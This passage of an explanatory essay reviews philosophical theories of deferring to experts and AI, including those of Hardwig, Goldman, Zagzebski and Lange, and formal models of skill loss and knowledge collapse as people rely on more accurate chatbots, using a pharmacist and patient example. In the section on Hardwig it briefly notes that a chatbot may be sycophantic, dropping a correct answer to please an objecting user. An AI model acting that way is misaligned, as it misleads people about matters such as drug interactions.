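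His argument rests on who can judge an objection. The patient can point out that she felt fine last year, and this may be a good point, but only someone with a pharmacist's training can tell whether it is, so the pharmacist should make the final decision. The patient may have to accept that her objection fails even though it still seems good to her. She does not need to find the best pharmacist, since even a mediocre one will know more than she does.

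Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer if she has reason to think that the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. He notes that such charges carry more weight coming from her than from another expert, who could test the arguments directly. If the experts disagree, he says, she should suspend belief or admit that she is choosing on grounds that aren't rational.

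Much of this seems to apply to an AI system that knows more than its user, but there are two difficulties. First, Hardwig defines experts by the inquiry they have carried out rather than by the truth of their views, because outsiders can often tell who has done the work when they can't tell who is right. A chatbot has no comparable history of inquiry, so the case for deferring to it depends on its accuracy, which he thought laypeople would struggle to establish. Second, a chatbot may be sycophantic. If the patient objects and the chatbot drops a correct answer to please her, her objection still decides the outcome.

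### Goldman's problem of picking out an expert

Hardwig describes a layperson's reliance on experts as at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether laypeople can make that reliance less blind without becoming experts themselves. He considers a person who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and can't use her own knowledge of the subject to choose between them. A patient whose chatbot and pharmacist disagreed would be in this position. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the arguments each side gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts by third parties (including credentials), signs of bias, and track records.

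A novice can rarely assess experts' arguments directly, because they contain what Goldman calls *esoteric* statements, whose truth she cannot determine. She can still watch the experts debate. If one rebuts every point and the other cannot reply, that is some evidence that the first knows more, though Goldman warns that a quick, polished performance may only reflect coaching. Chatbots make this evidence much weaker. They produce a fluent reply to almost any objection within seconds, even when they are wrong, so a pharmacist who has to stop and look something up could lose the debate while being right.

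Agreement between sources helps only if they are at least partly independent, and Goldman shows why with some probability theory. Suppose the patient thinks it equally likely that a pair of drugs is dangerous or safe. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct, calls the pair dangerous. Her odds rise to 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 to 1. Then a second chatbot, also right 80% of the time, agrees. She should multiply her odds by

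P(second says dangerous, given that the first did and the pair is dangerous) / P(second says dangerous, given that the first did and the pair is safe).

Suppose a patient asks two chatbots a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and they agree. If they err independently, the second is four times as likely to agree when the first is right as when it is wrong, so her odds rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1 and she can be 94% confident. If the second merely repeats the first, its agreement tells her nothing and she should stay at 80%. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so counting the followers adds nothing. She should also stay at 80% if the second chatbot agrees with the first only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether the first is right or wrong. Chatbots from different companies learn from much of the same text, and the patient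 has no easy way to find out how far their mistakes overlap.

Test scores and regulators' approvals serve as third-party appraisals of AI systems. Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement too, because the people who award them certify that a trainee has mastered what they consider fundamental. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the judgement of whoever awards it, and a chatbot's may come from the company selling it. To illustrate bias, Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. A chatbot's developer has a financial interest even though the chatbot itself does not, but a patient can at least find out who paid for the tests.

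Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust, but a novice seems unable to tell whether an expert's past answers were right. His solution is that some statements become checkable later. Hardly anyone can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

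Testers can also establish a track record more easily for an AI system than for a human expert. They can put ten thousand questions with known answers to one version of a model, which would be impractical with a pharmacist. The patient can't easily build such a record herself.

### Replacing one's own reasons

Goldman's evidence might convince the patient that the chatbot judges drug interactions better than she does, but it doesn't settle what she should then do with her memory of last year. Linda Zagzebski is the best-known defender of preemption, the view that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons. She takes the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows he is late, but that fact plays no part in his decision. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, holds that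 someone should treat a source this way if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing it than by working the matter out herself.

Zagzebski's main support for deferring is Raz's argument about track records. Suppose a patient gives extra weight to the answers of a chatbot more accurate than she is, but sometimes overrules them. She makes mistakes at the chatbot's rate when she follows it and at her own higher rate when she overrules it, so she would do best never to overrule it. Zagzebski also draws on experiments in which people and rats predict whether a light will flash green or red. If it flashes green 75% of the time, people tend to guess green about 75% of the time, so they are right on only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the flashes. Rats always choose green and are right on 75%.

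Zagzebski accepts that an object can have this kind of authority, and gives a GPS system as an example. A source has this authority because it is better placed to know, which can be true before it tells anyone anything. She grants that authority between people also involves a relationship of trust, which a navigation system doesn't offer. An accurate chatbot would therefore count as an authority in her weaker sense.

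Arnon Keren objects that Raz's argument leaves out a third option, which is for the patient to suspend judgement whenever she and the source disagree, and so avoid at least some errors. Zagzebski replies that an authority can suspend judgement as well, and that the patient will do best if she follows it in this too. The reply holds as long as the source indicates when it lacks the knowledge to answer, which chatbots don't do reliably. Zagzebski also concedes that someone who minds being wrong more than she values being right could reasonably withhold belief more often, and this applies to a patient who may faint if she is wrong.

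Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, makes two further objections. One is that preemption would make the beliefs of irrational communities rational. A woman raised among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that she does best by believing what they believe, because they shaped the beliefs she uses to judge. The other is that preemption would require people to believe outrageous claims made by those they regard as authorities. If a churchgoer regards her pastor as an authority on morals and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men, his word would replace all her evidence to the contrary, and she should believe him. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Lackey argues that even modified versions of the view can't deal with experts who prey on the people who defer to them.

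A preemptionist can answer that the pastor's remark shows he was never an authority. But to see this, the churchgoer has to use her own evidence about women, which his word was supposed to replace. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) identifies a related tension between using evidence to find an authority and then believing something on that authority. The patient's memory of last year is likewise both a reason to think the new pair is safe and a small piece of evidence about whether the chatbot gives false alarms.

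Lackey's alternative is to treat experts as advisers, whose word is strong evidence but is weighed with everything else a person knows. Nick Leonard supports this view by arguing that the opinions of apprentices sometimes count too. If a trainee pharmacist doubts a prescription that her supervisor has approved, it would be strange to give her doubts no weight, as preemption seems to require. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends a mixed position, on which the circumstances determine whether to treat an expert as an authority or an adviser.

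### A disagreement worked through

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this dispute when the source is very accurate. Suppose the patient and a chatbot answer the same yes-or-no questions about whether pairs of drugs are safe together. She is right 70% of the time, and whether one of them makes a mistake has no bearing on whether the other does. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the chatbot's accuracy is 80%, then out of 100 questions the chatbot alone is right on 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 24, and the patient alone is right on 0.2 × 0.7 × 100 = 14. The chatbot is therefore right in 24 of their 38 disagreements, or 63%. For an AI with accuracy *a* and a person with accuracy *p*, the formula is

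P(AI right, given that they disagree) = *a*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)*p*].

| AI's accuracy | How often they disagree | AI right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38% | 63% | 90% |
| 95% | 32% | 89% | 98% |
| 99% | 30% | 98% | over 99% |

The case for deferring gets stronger as the chatbot becomes more accurate. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, a patient who always defers gives up a correct answer in more than a third of her disagreements with it. If it is right 99% of the time, she does so in about one in 43.

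With only these figures to go on, someone who preempts and someone who weighs the evidence will both side with the chatbot in every disagreement, but they should differ in how confident they are. A patient who ignores her own opinion is 80% sure of an answer from the weakest chatbot in the table, whether or not she agrees with it. A patient who weighs the evidence is 90% sure when she and the chatbot agree and 63% sure when they disagree, which gives her good reason to call a pharmacist before taking any medicine when they disagree.

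Weighing helps more if she knows which of her opinions are good. Suppose that half the questions concern medicines she has taken for years, on which she is right 90% of the time, and that she guesses on the other half. Her average is still 70%. On the familiar medicines, a chatbot that is 80% accurate would be right in only 31% of their disagreements, so she should keep her own answer. She would then be right 85% of the time overall, compared with 80% if she always deferred. Raz's argument doesn't apply to her, because he assumes she has no other relevant information. But if the chatbot were 95% accurate on both kinds of question, she should defer even on the familiar medicines, where it would be right in 68% of disagreements. As AI systems improve, there are fewer questions on which a person should keep their own answer.

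The patient's and the chatbot's errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because some questions are hard for everyone and the patient may have read the same websites that the chatbot learned from. If the chatbot is right on 80% of questions and the patient on 70%, with independent errors both would be wrong on 6 questions in 100. If both are wrong on 15 instead, the chatbot alone is right on 15 and the patient alone on 5. They then disagree less often, and the chatbot is right in 75% of the disagreements. Their agreement is also less informative, since a shared answer is right 81% of the time instead of 90%. If they were never both wrong, the chatbot would be right in 60% of disagreements. In all these cases, the more accurate party is right in more than half of the disagreements, because it is right on more questions overall and the two score equally where they agree.

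Applying that result can lead her to the wrong choice if the chatbot's accuracy was measured on other kinds of question. In the previous section's example, the chatbot was right about 97% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on rare pairs of drugs. If the patient puts 97% into the formula, she will conclude that the chatbot has a 93% chance of being right when they disagree. If the pair is rare, and she is still right 70% of the time on such pairs, the true figure is 39% and she should have kept her own answer.

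An accuracy score also counts all mistakes equally. If 95% of the pairs people ask about are safe, a chatbot that calls every pair safe will be 95% accurate and will miss every dangerous combination. Before deferring to a chatbot, a patient needs to know how often it misses a danger as well as how often it is right.

### Machines as epistemic authorities

Few philosophers have applied these theories of authority to AI. Rico Hauswald defines an authority by its function. It must be better placed than others to supply reliable knowledge, but it doesn't need beliefs of its own. In a 2024 discussion of medical algorithms whose workings nobody can inspect, Andreas Wolkenstein accepted that they could count as authorities but criticised the idea that their results should completely replace a patient's other convictions. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues, by contrast, that high predictive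 accuracy can't give an AI system genuine expertise. The arithmetic lends some support to Bell's doubts about revising concepts to fit AI, since the result is the same whether or not the chatbot counts as an expert.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some systems could be *artificial epistemic authorities*, which are roughly systems that are much better placed than the user to answer questions in some field, and that the user correctly recognises as such. He considers the view that their outputs should preempt, or replace, the user's own reasons, and argues that the old objections to preemption apply with more force to machines. A strong record makes an AI look infallible, so users may assume that it has already taken account of what they know. An AI can also shape what people read and see, which makes it harder for them to discover that their surroundings have misled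 them. And a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained verdict is left with no reasons.

Lange says that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt and offer no reasoning that users can follow. This description fits an image classifier better than a current chatbot, which often hedges and explains its answers. But a chatbot's explanations may not reflect how it reached its answer, so they are less useful for finding errors than a doctor's.

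Lange's own proposal is that an AI's output should contribute to a person's reasons without replacing them. By default, the user defers to a recognised authority. She withholds or reconsiders her deference in four situations:

- the question falls outside the field in which testers have validated the system;
- there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making mistakes;
- a human or AI of comparable reliability disagrees with it;
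- she has reasons that it plausibly hasn't considered.

The last condition would let the patient use what happened last year. She could tell the chatbot about it and ask again, as Lange suggests, or weigh it against the answer herself. Her own disagreement wouldn't satisfy the third condition, because she is less reliable than the chatbot. If none of the conditions applies, she defers. Most laypeople would therefore usually form much the same beliefs under Lange's rule as under preemption. The difference is that Lange's rule includes reasons to stop deferring, some of which are hard for her to detect. For example, she can't tell that a rare pair falls outside the validated range unless somebody has published it.

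Lange also claims that conditional deference protects human expertise, since doctors and engineers have to stay active enough to notice when one of the conditions applies. That seems optimistic, because if the conditions almost never apply, a pharmacist could follow the rule for months and hardly exercise her judgement. Lange thinks few current AI systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system needs sustained accuracy, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to tell when they shouldn't defer. He considers narrow medical imaging systems the closest, if they have passed rigorous clinical validation and let clinicians question odd results.

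### Understanding

A patient who defers to an accurate chatbot may learn that verapamil and Paxlovid interact without learning why. Hardwig accepts that people can know things in this way. If an eminent physicist tells him that a quark is a fundamental particle, he may know that it is, even though he has no idea what a quark is. For readers who find this hard to accept, he offers the alternative that the knowledge belongs to the community of physicists as a whole and not to him. Zagzebski thinks moral beliefs can rest on authority but moral understanding can't, though other people can help someone reach it.

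Understanding is useful in practice because it applies to more than one question. Paxlovid contains a drug that slows the body's breakdown of verapamil, so more verapamil stays in the blood. A patient who understands this can see that other medicines might cause the same problem, and that taking the tablets a few hours apart may not solve it. If she has only the answer, she must ask again each time. A good chatbot will also give her an explanation she can follow if she asks, so AI can add to people's understanding when they ask for explanations and think about the replies.

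Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, worry that people will feel they understand when they don't. A search engine used to return a page of documents and leave the reader to compare them, whereas a chatbot merges its sources into one finished answer. They call the condition that may result *epistemia*, in which plausible language replaces evaluation and people feel they know something without having done the work of judging it. They also argue that language models only complete patterns in text, and that making them larger doesn't change this. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that a patient should rely on her own opinion, because a system that completes patterns can still be right far more often than she is. Their concern that people skip the work of judging still applies, however accurate the answers become.

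### Intellectual autonomy

Intellectual autonomy is, roughly, a person's control over her own thinking. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, finds a tension between autonomy and the love of truth. A healthy intellectual life seems to include thinking some things through for oneself, but anyone who takes a question seriously should use the best available way to answer it, which is typically to rely on someone else. This tension increases as AI becomes more accurate, because relying on AI becomes the best available way to answer more questions.

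Zagzebski answers that autonomy differs from self-reliance. An autonomous person governs herself by reflecting as carefully as she can on what to believe. If she does this honestly, she will notice that some sources are better than she is at finding the truth, and by her own standards she must then believe them. She can therefore exercise autonomy by choosing well whom to rely on.

J. Adam Carter reached a compatible view in *Intellectual Autonomy, Epistemic Dependence and Cognitive Enhancement* (2020), which considers more extreme aids, such as smart drugs and brain–computer interfaces that improve the thinking of healthy people. In his account, an autonomous thinker may rely on outside help to an appropriate extent, as long as she still directs her own thinking. Some enhancements threaten that self-direction, but others don't, and he argues that certain extreme ones could even form part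 of a person's autonomy. By this standard, a patient still directs her own inquiry when a chatbot answers her question, but she gives up some of that direction if the system also decides which questions she should ask. Marchal and colleagues expect future AI agents to begin anticipating users' needs before users state them.

The reply that autonomy means choosing well is persuasive when a patient has compared the pharmacy chain's test results with the alternatives. It is less persuasive when she uses whichever chatbot came with her phone, because even if it is a good source, she chose it only by luck. Lackey's point about insular communities also applies. If the patient asks the chatbot how far she should rely on chatbots, the judgement that was supposed to make her deference autonomous comes from the source she is judging.

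### Noticing that a source has become less reliable

Preemption, weighing and Lange's conditions all assume that the patient would find out if the chatbot became worse. Suppose an unannounced update lowers its accuracy from 95% to 80%. The patient could notice the drop if the chatbot's answers began to differ from their own more often.

This works better the more accurate one's own answers are. If errors are independent, a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time would disagree with the chatbot on 9.5% of questions before the update and 23% afterwards, and would probably notice the change fairly soon. The patient, who is right 70% of the time, would disagree on 32% before and 38% afterwards, and would need to keep careful count over hundreds of questions to be confident that anything had changed. Someone who guesses would disagree half the time before and after the update.

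If the pharmacist loses her skill through lack of practice, she moves from the first position towards the last. Even if deferring had been the best choice on every question she faced, she would be less able to tell when it no longer was.

A person who reads the chatbot's answer before forming her own has a similar problem, because she may never notice a disagreement. Other people could monitor the chatbot for her, and the pharmacy chain could rerun its tests after every update. But Marchal and colleagues worry that human critical review of AI agents could become obsolete. Most patients will need someone else to do this monitoring, and those people will need to form their own answers before reading the chatbot's.

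## Mathematical models of how reliance grows as AI improves

To monitor a chatbot, a pharmacist has to work out her own answers before she reads the chatbot's, which takes time from other work. As the chatbot improves, she finds fewer mistakes per hour and has more reason to stop checking. Several research groups have modelled what may follow for one person's skill and for a profession's shared knowledge. None has calibrated a model to long-run data on people who use AI, so the models can show how, and under what assumptions, better AI might deepen dependency, but not how likely this is or how long it would take.

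### When checking stops paying

Simple arithmetic shows why a sensible person might stop checking. (The model below is only an illustration with invented numbers, and does not come from a published study.) Checking an answer pays when

error rate × chance of detection × cost of an error > cost of checking.

Suppose the pharmacist detects 80% of errors when she checks, each missed error costs 100, and each check costs 2. If 10% of the chatbot's answers are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × 100 = 8, which is more than the 2 it costs, so she checks every answer. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and on average she catches 80 of those and misses 20. The total cost is 20 × 100 + 1,000 × 2 = 4,000.

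Now suppose that only 2% of answers are wrong. A check would save 1.6 and cost 2, so she stops checking. The chatbot makes 20 errors in 1,000 answers, and all 20 reach patients, the same number as when it made five times as many errors.

By these figures she was right to stop checking, because the total cost is now 2,000 and would have been 2,400 if she had continued and caught 16 of the 20 errors. But at an error rate of 3% she would still check, and only 6 errors would get through. Reducing the error rate from 3% to 2% therefore more than triples the errors that reach patients, from 6 to 20, even though it lowers the total cost from 2,600 to 2,000.

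The figures also assume that she considers all the harm an error does. If an error does 100 units of harm to the patient but only 20 to her, checking won't be worth it to her even at an error rate of 10%, and all 100 errors will get through.

### Errors that are harder to spot

So far the chance of detection has stayed at 80%. It may fall as AI improves, because the remaining errors may be harder to spot. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people may accept an output unchecked when checking it would take more time and attention than they can spare. Finding an error takes more effort in a long, sophisticated answer than in a short, clumsy one. Developers also tend to hear about the errors that users notice, so unnoticed errors are more likely to remain.

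These arguments are plausible, but they aren't measurements. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that reported incidents of overreliance had increased as AI spread. The number of these reports would rise with wider use even if people had become no worse at spotting errors.

If errors do become harder to spot, the arithmetic changes:

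| Error rate | Chance of detection | Does checking pay? | Errors let through per 1,000 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | yes | 20 | 4,000 |
| 5% | 80% | yes | 10 | 3,000 |
| 5% | 30% | no | 50 | 5,000 |
| 2% | 80% | no | 20 | 2,000 |

With an error rate of 5% and a 30% chance that a check catches an error, a check saves only 1.5, so the pharmacist stops checking and lets 50 errors through. The total cost is higher than it was with a chatbot that made twice as many errors. If the chance of catching an error stayed the same, a lower error rate would always lower the total cost.

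The effect of improvement depends largely on whether the AI makes more hidden errors or just fewer obvious ones. The original chatbot made 80 errors per 1,000 answers that the pharmacist would catch and 20 that she would miss. If its developer fixes only errors she would catch, she becomes less likely to detect a remaining error, but she is never worse off overall, because there are still only 20 hidden errors. Better AI can leave her worse off in this way only if plausible errors replace some of the obvious ones, as in the table's third row, where there are 35 hidden errors.

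The chance of detection can also fall because the pharmacist loses skill. Suppose she stops checking when the error rate is 2%, and through lack of practice her chance of detecting an error drops to 30%. An update then raises the error rate to 5%. With her old skill, a check would save 4, and she would start checking again. With her reduced skill it saves only 1.5, so checking isn't worthwhile even if she knows about the update. She has become dependent on the chatbot through a series of decisions that each made sense at the time.

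### One person's skill and use of AI

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, study this feedback in more detail. For example, a trainee pharmacist might review many similar prescriptions each week, doing some herself and delegating the rest to an AI. Her skill, *s*, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best anyone could do alone. Her delegation, *d*, is the share of the work she hands over. The AI has a fixed skill, *a*, and work done with skill *s* carries a loss of (1 − *s*)², so a skill of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25.

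Her skill changes according to

rate of change of *s* = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *d*)(1 − *s*) − Δ × *d* × *s*].

The first term in the square brackets is learning, which grows with the share of the work she does herself and with how much she still has to learn. The second is forgetting, which grows with the share she delegates and with how much skill she has. Δ is the strength of forgetting. The factor in front keeps her skill between 0 and 1.

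Her delegation changes according to

rate of change of *d* = κ × *d*(1 − *d*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²].

The term in square brackets is now her loss minus the AI's loss. She delegates more when the AI does better work than she does, and less when it does worse. κ sets how quickly her habits change. She ignores how delegating will affect her skill later.

If she always delegated the same share of her work, only the first equation would matter. With a decay strength of 2, someone who always delegates 20% ends up with a skill of 0.67, and someone who always delegates half ends up at 0.33. Each loses some skill, but their final level doesn't depend on their starting level.

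When delegation responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes. In one, the trainee does all the work herself and her skill reaches 1. In the other, she delegates everything and her skill falls to 0. Between them is a *saddle point*, where learning balances forgetting and she does exactly as well as the AI. In practice nobody stays there, because a small push can send a person towards either outcome. It lies at a skill of *a* and a delegation of

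(1 − *a*) / (1 − *a* + Δ*a*).

A boundary runs through the saddle point, and it never slopes downwards as skill increases. People who start below the boundary keep their skill, while those who start above it become fully dependent. Huang and Vishnoi prove that improving the AI never raises the boundary, and that for any starting point, a sufficiently skilled AI makes the person fully dependent.

Take a trainee who starts with a skill of 0.6 and delegates 20% of her work, with a decay strength of 2:

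| | AI skill 0.5 | AI skill 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at the saddle point | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Delegation at the saddle point | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| What happens to the trainee | keeps her skill | loses her skill |
| Loss of a fully dependent user, with the AI | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Loss of a fully dependent user, without the AI | 1 | 1 |

She starts with more skill and less delegation than the saddle point for the weaker AI, which puts her below the boundary, but with less skill and more delegation than the saddle point for the stronger AI, which puts her above it. The stronger AI makes her dependent and also makes dependency look less harmful. A fully dependent user's loss while the AI is available falls from 0.25 with the weaker AI to 0.04 with the stronger one, but she is equally helpless without it in both cases. An employer who looked only at finished work would see less to worry about with the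 stronger AI, although more of the staff would be on their way to losing their skills.

Even a test of her unaided skill might miss the problem at first, because her skill initially rises with either AI. The learning term starts at 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the forgetting term at 2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.24. But her own loss is 0.16, and she sees that the stronger AI's is only 0.04, so she gradually delegates more. Once she delegates about a quarter of her work, forgetting exceeds learning and her skill begins to fall. This widens the gap between her and the AI, so she delegates even more.

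Beginners are the most exposed because the boundary is low when skill is low, so even light use of AI can put them above it. The student in the first section who used a chatbot from her first week of lectures is in a similar position. Skilled people can also start above the boundary if they delegate heavily enough, unless their skill is perfect.

### Early gains and later losses

Huang and Vishnoi also compare a person who has an AI with the same person working alone. In their model, someone who starts out less skilled than the AI does better with it for a while, but always reaches a point after which she would have done better without it. This is because a person who practises alone keeps improving and eventually overtakes any AI that isn't perfect.

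A better AI can delay that moment considerably. Without AI, the first equation reduces to *s*(1 − *s*)², so a person who starts with a skill of 0.4 takes about seven times as long to match an AI with a skill of 0.8 as to match one with a skill of 0.5. A study long enough to reveal the harm from the weaker AI could therefore end while the stronger one still looked beneficial.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that practice leads to perfection, and no pharmacist will ever memorise every drug interaction. If practice could take her only to a skill of 0.7, her lowest loss would be 0.09, and an AI with a skill of 0.8 would reduce it to 0.04 for as long as it stayed available. Her unaided performance would still suffer, but she would no longer do worse in the long run when she had the AI.

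People may also learn from the AI's answers. When Huang and Vishnoi add this to the model, a fully dependent user keeps some skill. If learning from the AI is as strong as forgetting, she keeps half the AI's skill (0.25 with the weaker AI and 0.4 with the stronger). So a better AI could make more people dependent but leave them with more skill than a weaker AI would.

The model also assumes that the trainee is short-sighted, which may not hold, since people often practise skills they expect to need. Suppose she applied a penalty of 0.21 to every task she delegated. She would then treat the AI with a skill of 0.8 as if its skill were only 0.5, and would keep her own skill. A person who overestimates the AI would instead delegate as if it were better than it is.

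Huang and Vishnoi tried several other changes, such as giving the person two skills instead of one and letting the AI improve over time. They found two outcomes in each version, though in some cases they relied on simulations rather than a proof. When the AI improves, someone who would have kept her skill can lose it, because the boundary between the two outcomes moves past her while she learns.

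### A profession's shared knowledge

A person who loses her skill can still ask a colleague, but the colleague may be relying on AI too. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a whole community and distinguishes general from context-specific knowledge. *General knowledge* is useful to everyone, like the fact that Paxlovid slows the breakdown of verapamil. *Context-specific knowledge* concerns one case, such as how a particular patient's blood pressure has responded to her tablets. A good decision needs both, and in the model, knowledge about the patient is worth nothing without the general knowledge to interpret it.

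People acquire the two kinds of knowledge together. A pharmacist who works through a difficult case learns about her patient and a little about the drugs, which colleagues can use if she shares it. She does all the work, but most of the general knowledge she produces benefits other people. Economists call such a side effect an externality. She makes the effort to help this patient, so the profession gets its general knowledge largely as a by-product.

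The AI in the basic model gives advice about the particular case. It does some of what the pharmacist's effort was for, so she makes less effort, and the profession learns less. General knowledge also goes out of date as new drugs and diseases appear. If *K* is the precision of general knowledge, its value in the next period follows from

1 / *K*(next) = 1 / (*K* + *c* × *N* × *e*) + *v*,

where *e* is each person's effort, *N* is the number of people who pool what they learn, *c* is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and *v* is how much the world changes between periods.

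Suppose, for illustration, that *v* is 0.1 and people have to add 5 units per period to keep *K* at 5. If AI halves what they add and nothing else changes, *K* gradually falls to about 3.9 and stays there. But effort also depends on *K*, because facts about a patient are less useful to someone who knows less about medicine. So effort falls further, which lowers *K* again.

Whether this spiral stops depends on how strongly effort responds to its rewards, which Acemoglu and colleagues measure as an elasticity. If the elasticity is below 4, a community with any general knowledge recovers to a single stable level. Better AI lowers that level but doesn't trap the community at zero. If the elasticity is above 4, general knowledge can collapse to zero and stay there. A community then needs a minimum stock of knowledge to avoid collapse, and better AI raises that minimum. Above a certain AI accuracy,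 no stock is large enough and every community's general knowledge collapses.

An elasticity of 4 is a strong response, since people would cut their effort to one-sixteenth if the reward for a little extra effort halved. The critical elasticity also depends on how closely the two kinds of learning are linked. In an extension of the model where general learning grows with effort raised to a power β, the critical elasticity is 4/β. If β were 0.5, collapse to zero would require an elasticity above 8.

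In the model, a low elasticity rules out a sudden collapse at any finite level of AI accuracy. But general knowledge and the value of people's decisions still approach zero as the AI's accuracy increases without limit.

### How accurate the AI should be

AI therefore raises welfare directly by improving decisions about particular cases, and lowers it indirectly by eroding the general knowledge those decisions depend on. The direct benefit of further improvement shrinks as the advice approaches perfection, while losing general knowledge does more harm when little is left. Under a mild technical condition, Acemoglu and colleagues show that long-run welfare is highest at an intermediate accuracy, above which better AI makes people worse off. In some circumstances, the best accuracy may be zero.

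If effort is highly elastic, the best level of AI accuracy may be close to the level at which knowledge collapses. In very large communities, the ratio of the best level to the collapse level approaches 1/α, where α describes how steeply the burden of effort rises and the elasticity is 1/(α − 1). An elasticity of 5 gives an α of 1.2, so the best level is about 83% of the collapse level. A regulator who aimed for the best level and overshot by more than 20% would cause the collapse.

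Pooling human knowledge has the opposite effect to more accurate AI advice. When more people share what they learn, the same effort adds more to general knowledge, which makes further effort more rewarding. In the model, better pooling always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, but it becomes less effective as the community grows. Once the community is very large, each tenfold increase in the number of people sharing knowledge raises the AI accuracy it can tolerate without collapse by only about the same fixed amount.

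AI can help with pooling, for example by summarising thousands of case reports. Acemoglu and colleagues include this in an extension of their model and find that very accurate AI still destroys general knowledge unless pooling improves quickly enough alongside it. In a companion paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that AI systems that combine people's beliefs can't reliably improve learning if they update too quickly. They also find that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one worsens learning on at least one subject. The benefit of pooling may therefore depend on who does it and how.

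### The proposed cap on accuracy

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who can make the AI's recommendations less accurate by adding random noise. In the case where knowledge can collapse, they find that the best policy has two phases. The regulator first suppresses the recommendations completely, so that people have to rebuild general knowledge, and then lets the AI return but caps its accuracy at the best long-run level. A community that already has enough general knowledge can skip the first phase.

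The result depends on measuring success by average welfare over an unlimited future, which a temporary phase doesn't affect, however long it lasts. Thirty years without AI advice would leave that average unchanged, though it would matter to everyone who was ill during those years. The policy also works only if general knowledge hasn't already fallen so low that people couldn't rebuild it without AI.

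In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) consider a cap on AI accuracy politically infeasible. A company that made its product less accurate would lose customers to competitors, and a country that leads in AI has little interest in a treaty that limits it. Accuracy also has many dimensions, which makes a limit hard to define and enforce. They think rules for particular professions might work better, and see more promise in pooling validated human knowledge, which Acemoglu and colleagues also found beneficial.

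Even if governments could agree on a cap, they would not know where to set it, because the best accuracy depends on the elasticity of effort and on how quickly general knowledge goes out of date, and nobody has measured either well enough. If the elasticity is low, a strict cap could deprive patients of better advice even though no collapse would have happened without it.

### Objections to the collapse model

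The danger of a sudden collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate. Kallel and El Louadi consider it the most important quantity to measure and expect it to vary between fields. Doctors and lawyers have licences, reputations and the threat of lawsuits to keep them learning, while people who only want a task finished may stop learning as soon as AI can do it for them. Acemoglu and colleagues also note that professional standards, such as a minimum number of years of medical training, can make effort less elastic. But a licence may do more to keep people in training than to keep them thinking about each case. A pharmacist can complete every required course and still accept the AI's advice on every difficult prescription, and in the model, new general knowledge comes from her own work on those cases.

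Everyone in the model lives for a single period, has the same motives and produces general knowledge only by accident. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects that this leaves out the older members that human communities have always had, who pass on what they know. She draws on research by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues about the role of grandmothers in human evolution. An experienced pharmacist who trains beginners, for example, isn't working for the reward that AI takes away, so she may keep teaching when others stop learning. Robbins argues that even a few such people would keep general knowledge from falling to zero.

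In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a steady supply of knowledge that doesn't depend on the effort of AI users has the same effect as *synthetic data*, which AI systems generate themselves. They include synthetic data in an extension of the model and find that general knowledge then always stays above zero. But it still falls as the AI's advice becomes more accurate, so a community can end up with very little. The supply of knowledge from experienced people may also shrink. Today's senior pharmacists learned by working through difficult cases as beginners. If beginners now leave those cases to AI, fewer people may be able to teach in thirty years.

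A further objection is that AI can discover general knowledge itself. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures and has added to the knowledge available to all biologists. AI might also help people share more of what they learn, for instance by helping a pharmacist turn a difficult case into a published report. If these effects are large enough, general knowledge could grow even while people make less effort.

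Acemoglu and colleagues come closest to replying in their extension on synthetic data. They accept that AI can produce new knowledge where a computer can verify the results, as in games and formal proofs, but doubt that this works as well where verification is slow or expensive. Drug interactions are probably closer to the second kind, since a new claim about them may need evidence from patients. The extension shows that better advice on individual cases reduces general knowledge if the supply of synthetic data stays the same, and that more synthetic data increases it. Progress in AI is likely to improve the advice and increase the supply of synthetic data, and the result doesn't establish which effect would be larger.

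Discoveries by AI would also solve only part of the problem. Suppose AI systems produced all new knowledge about drugs, and pharmacists could use it but no longer judge it. Patients might get excellent advice, and this would not count as a collapse in the model, but pharmacists would depend on AI to determine what was true.

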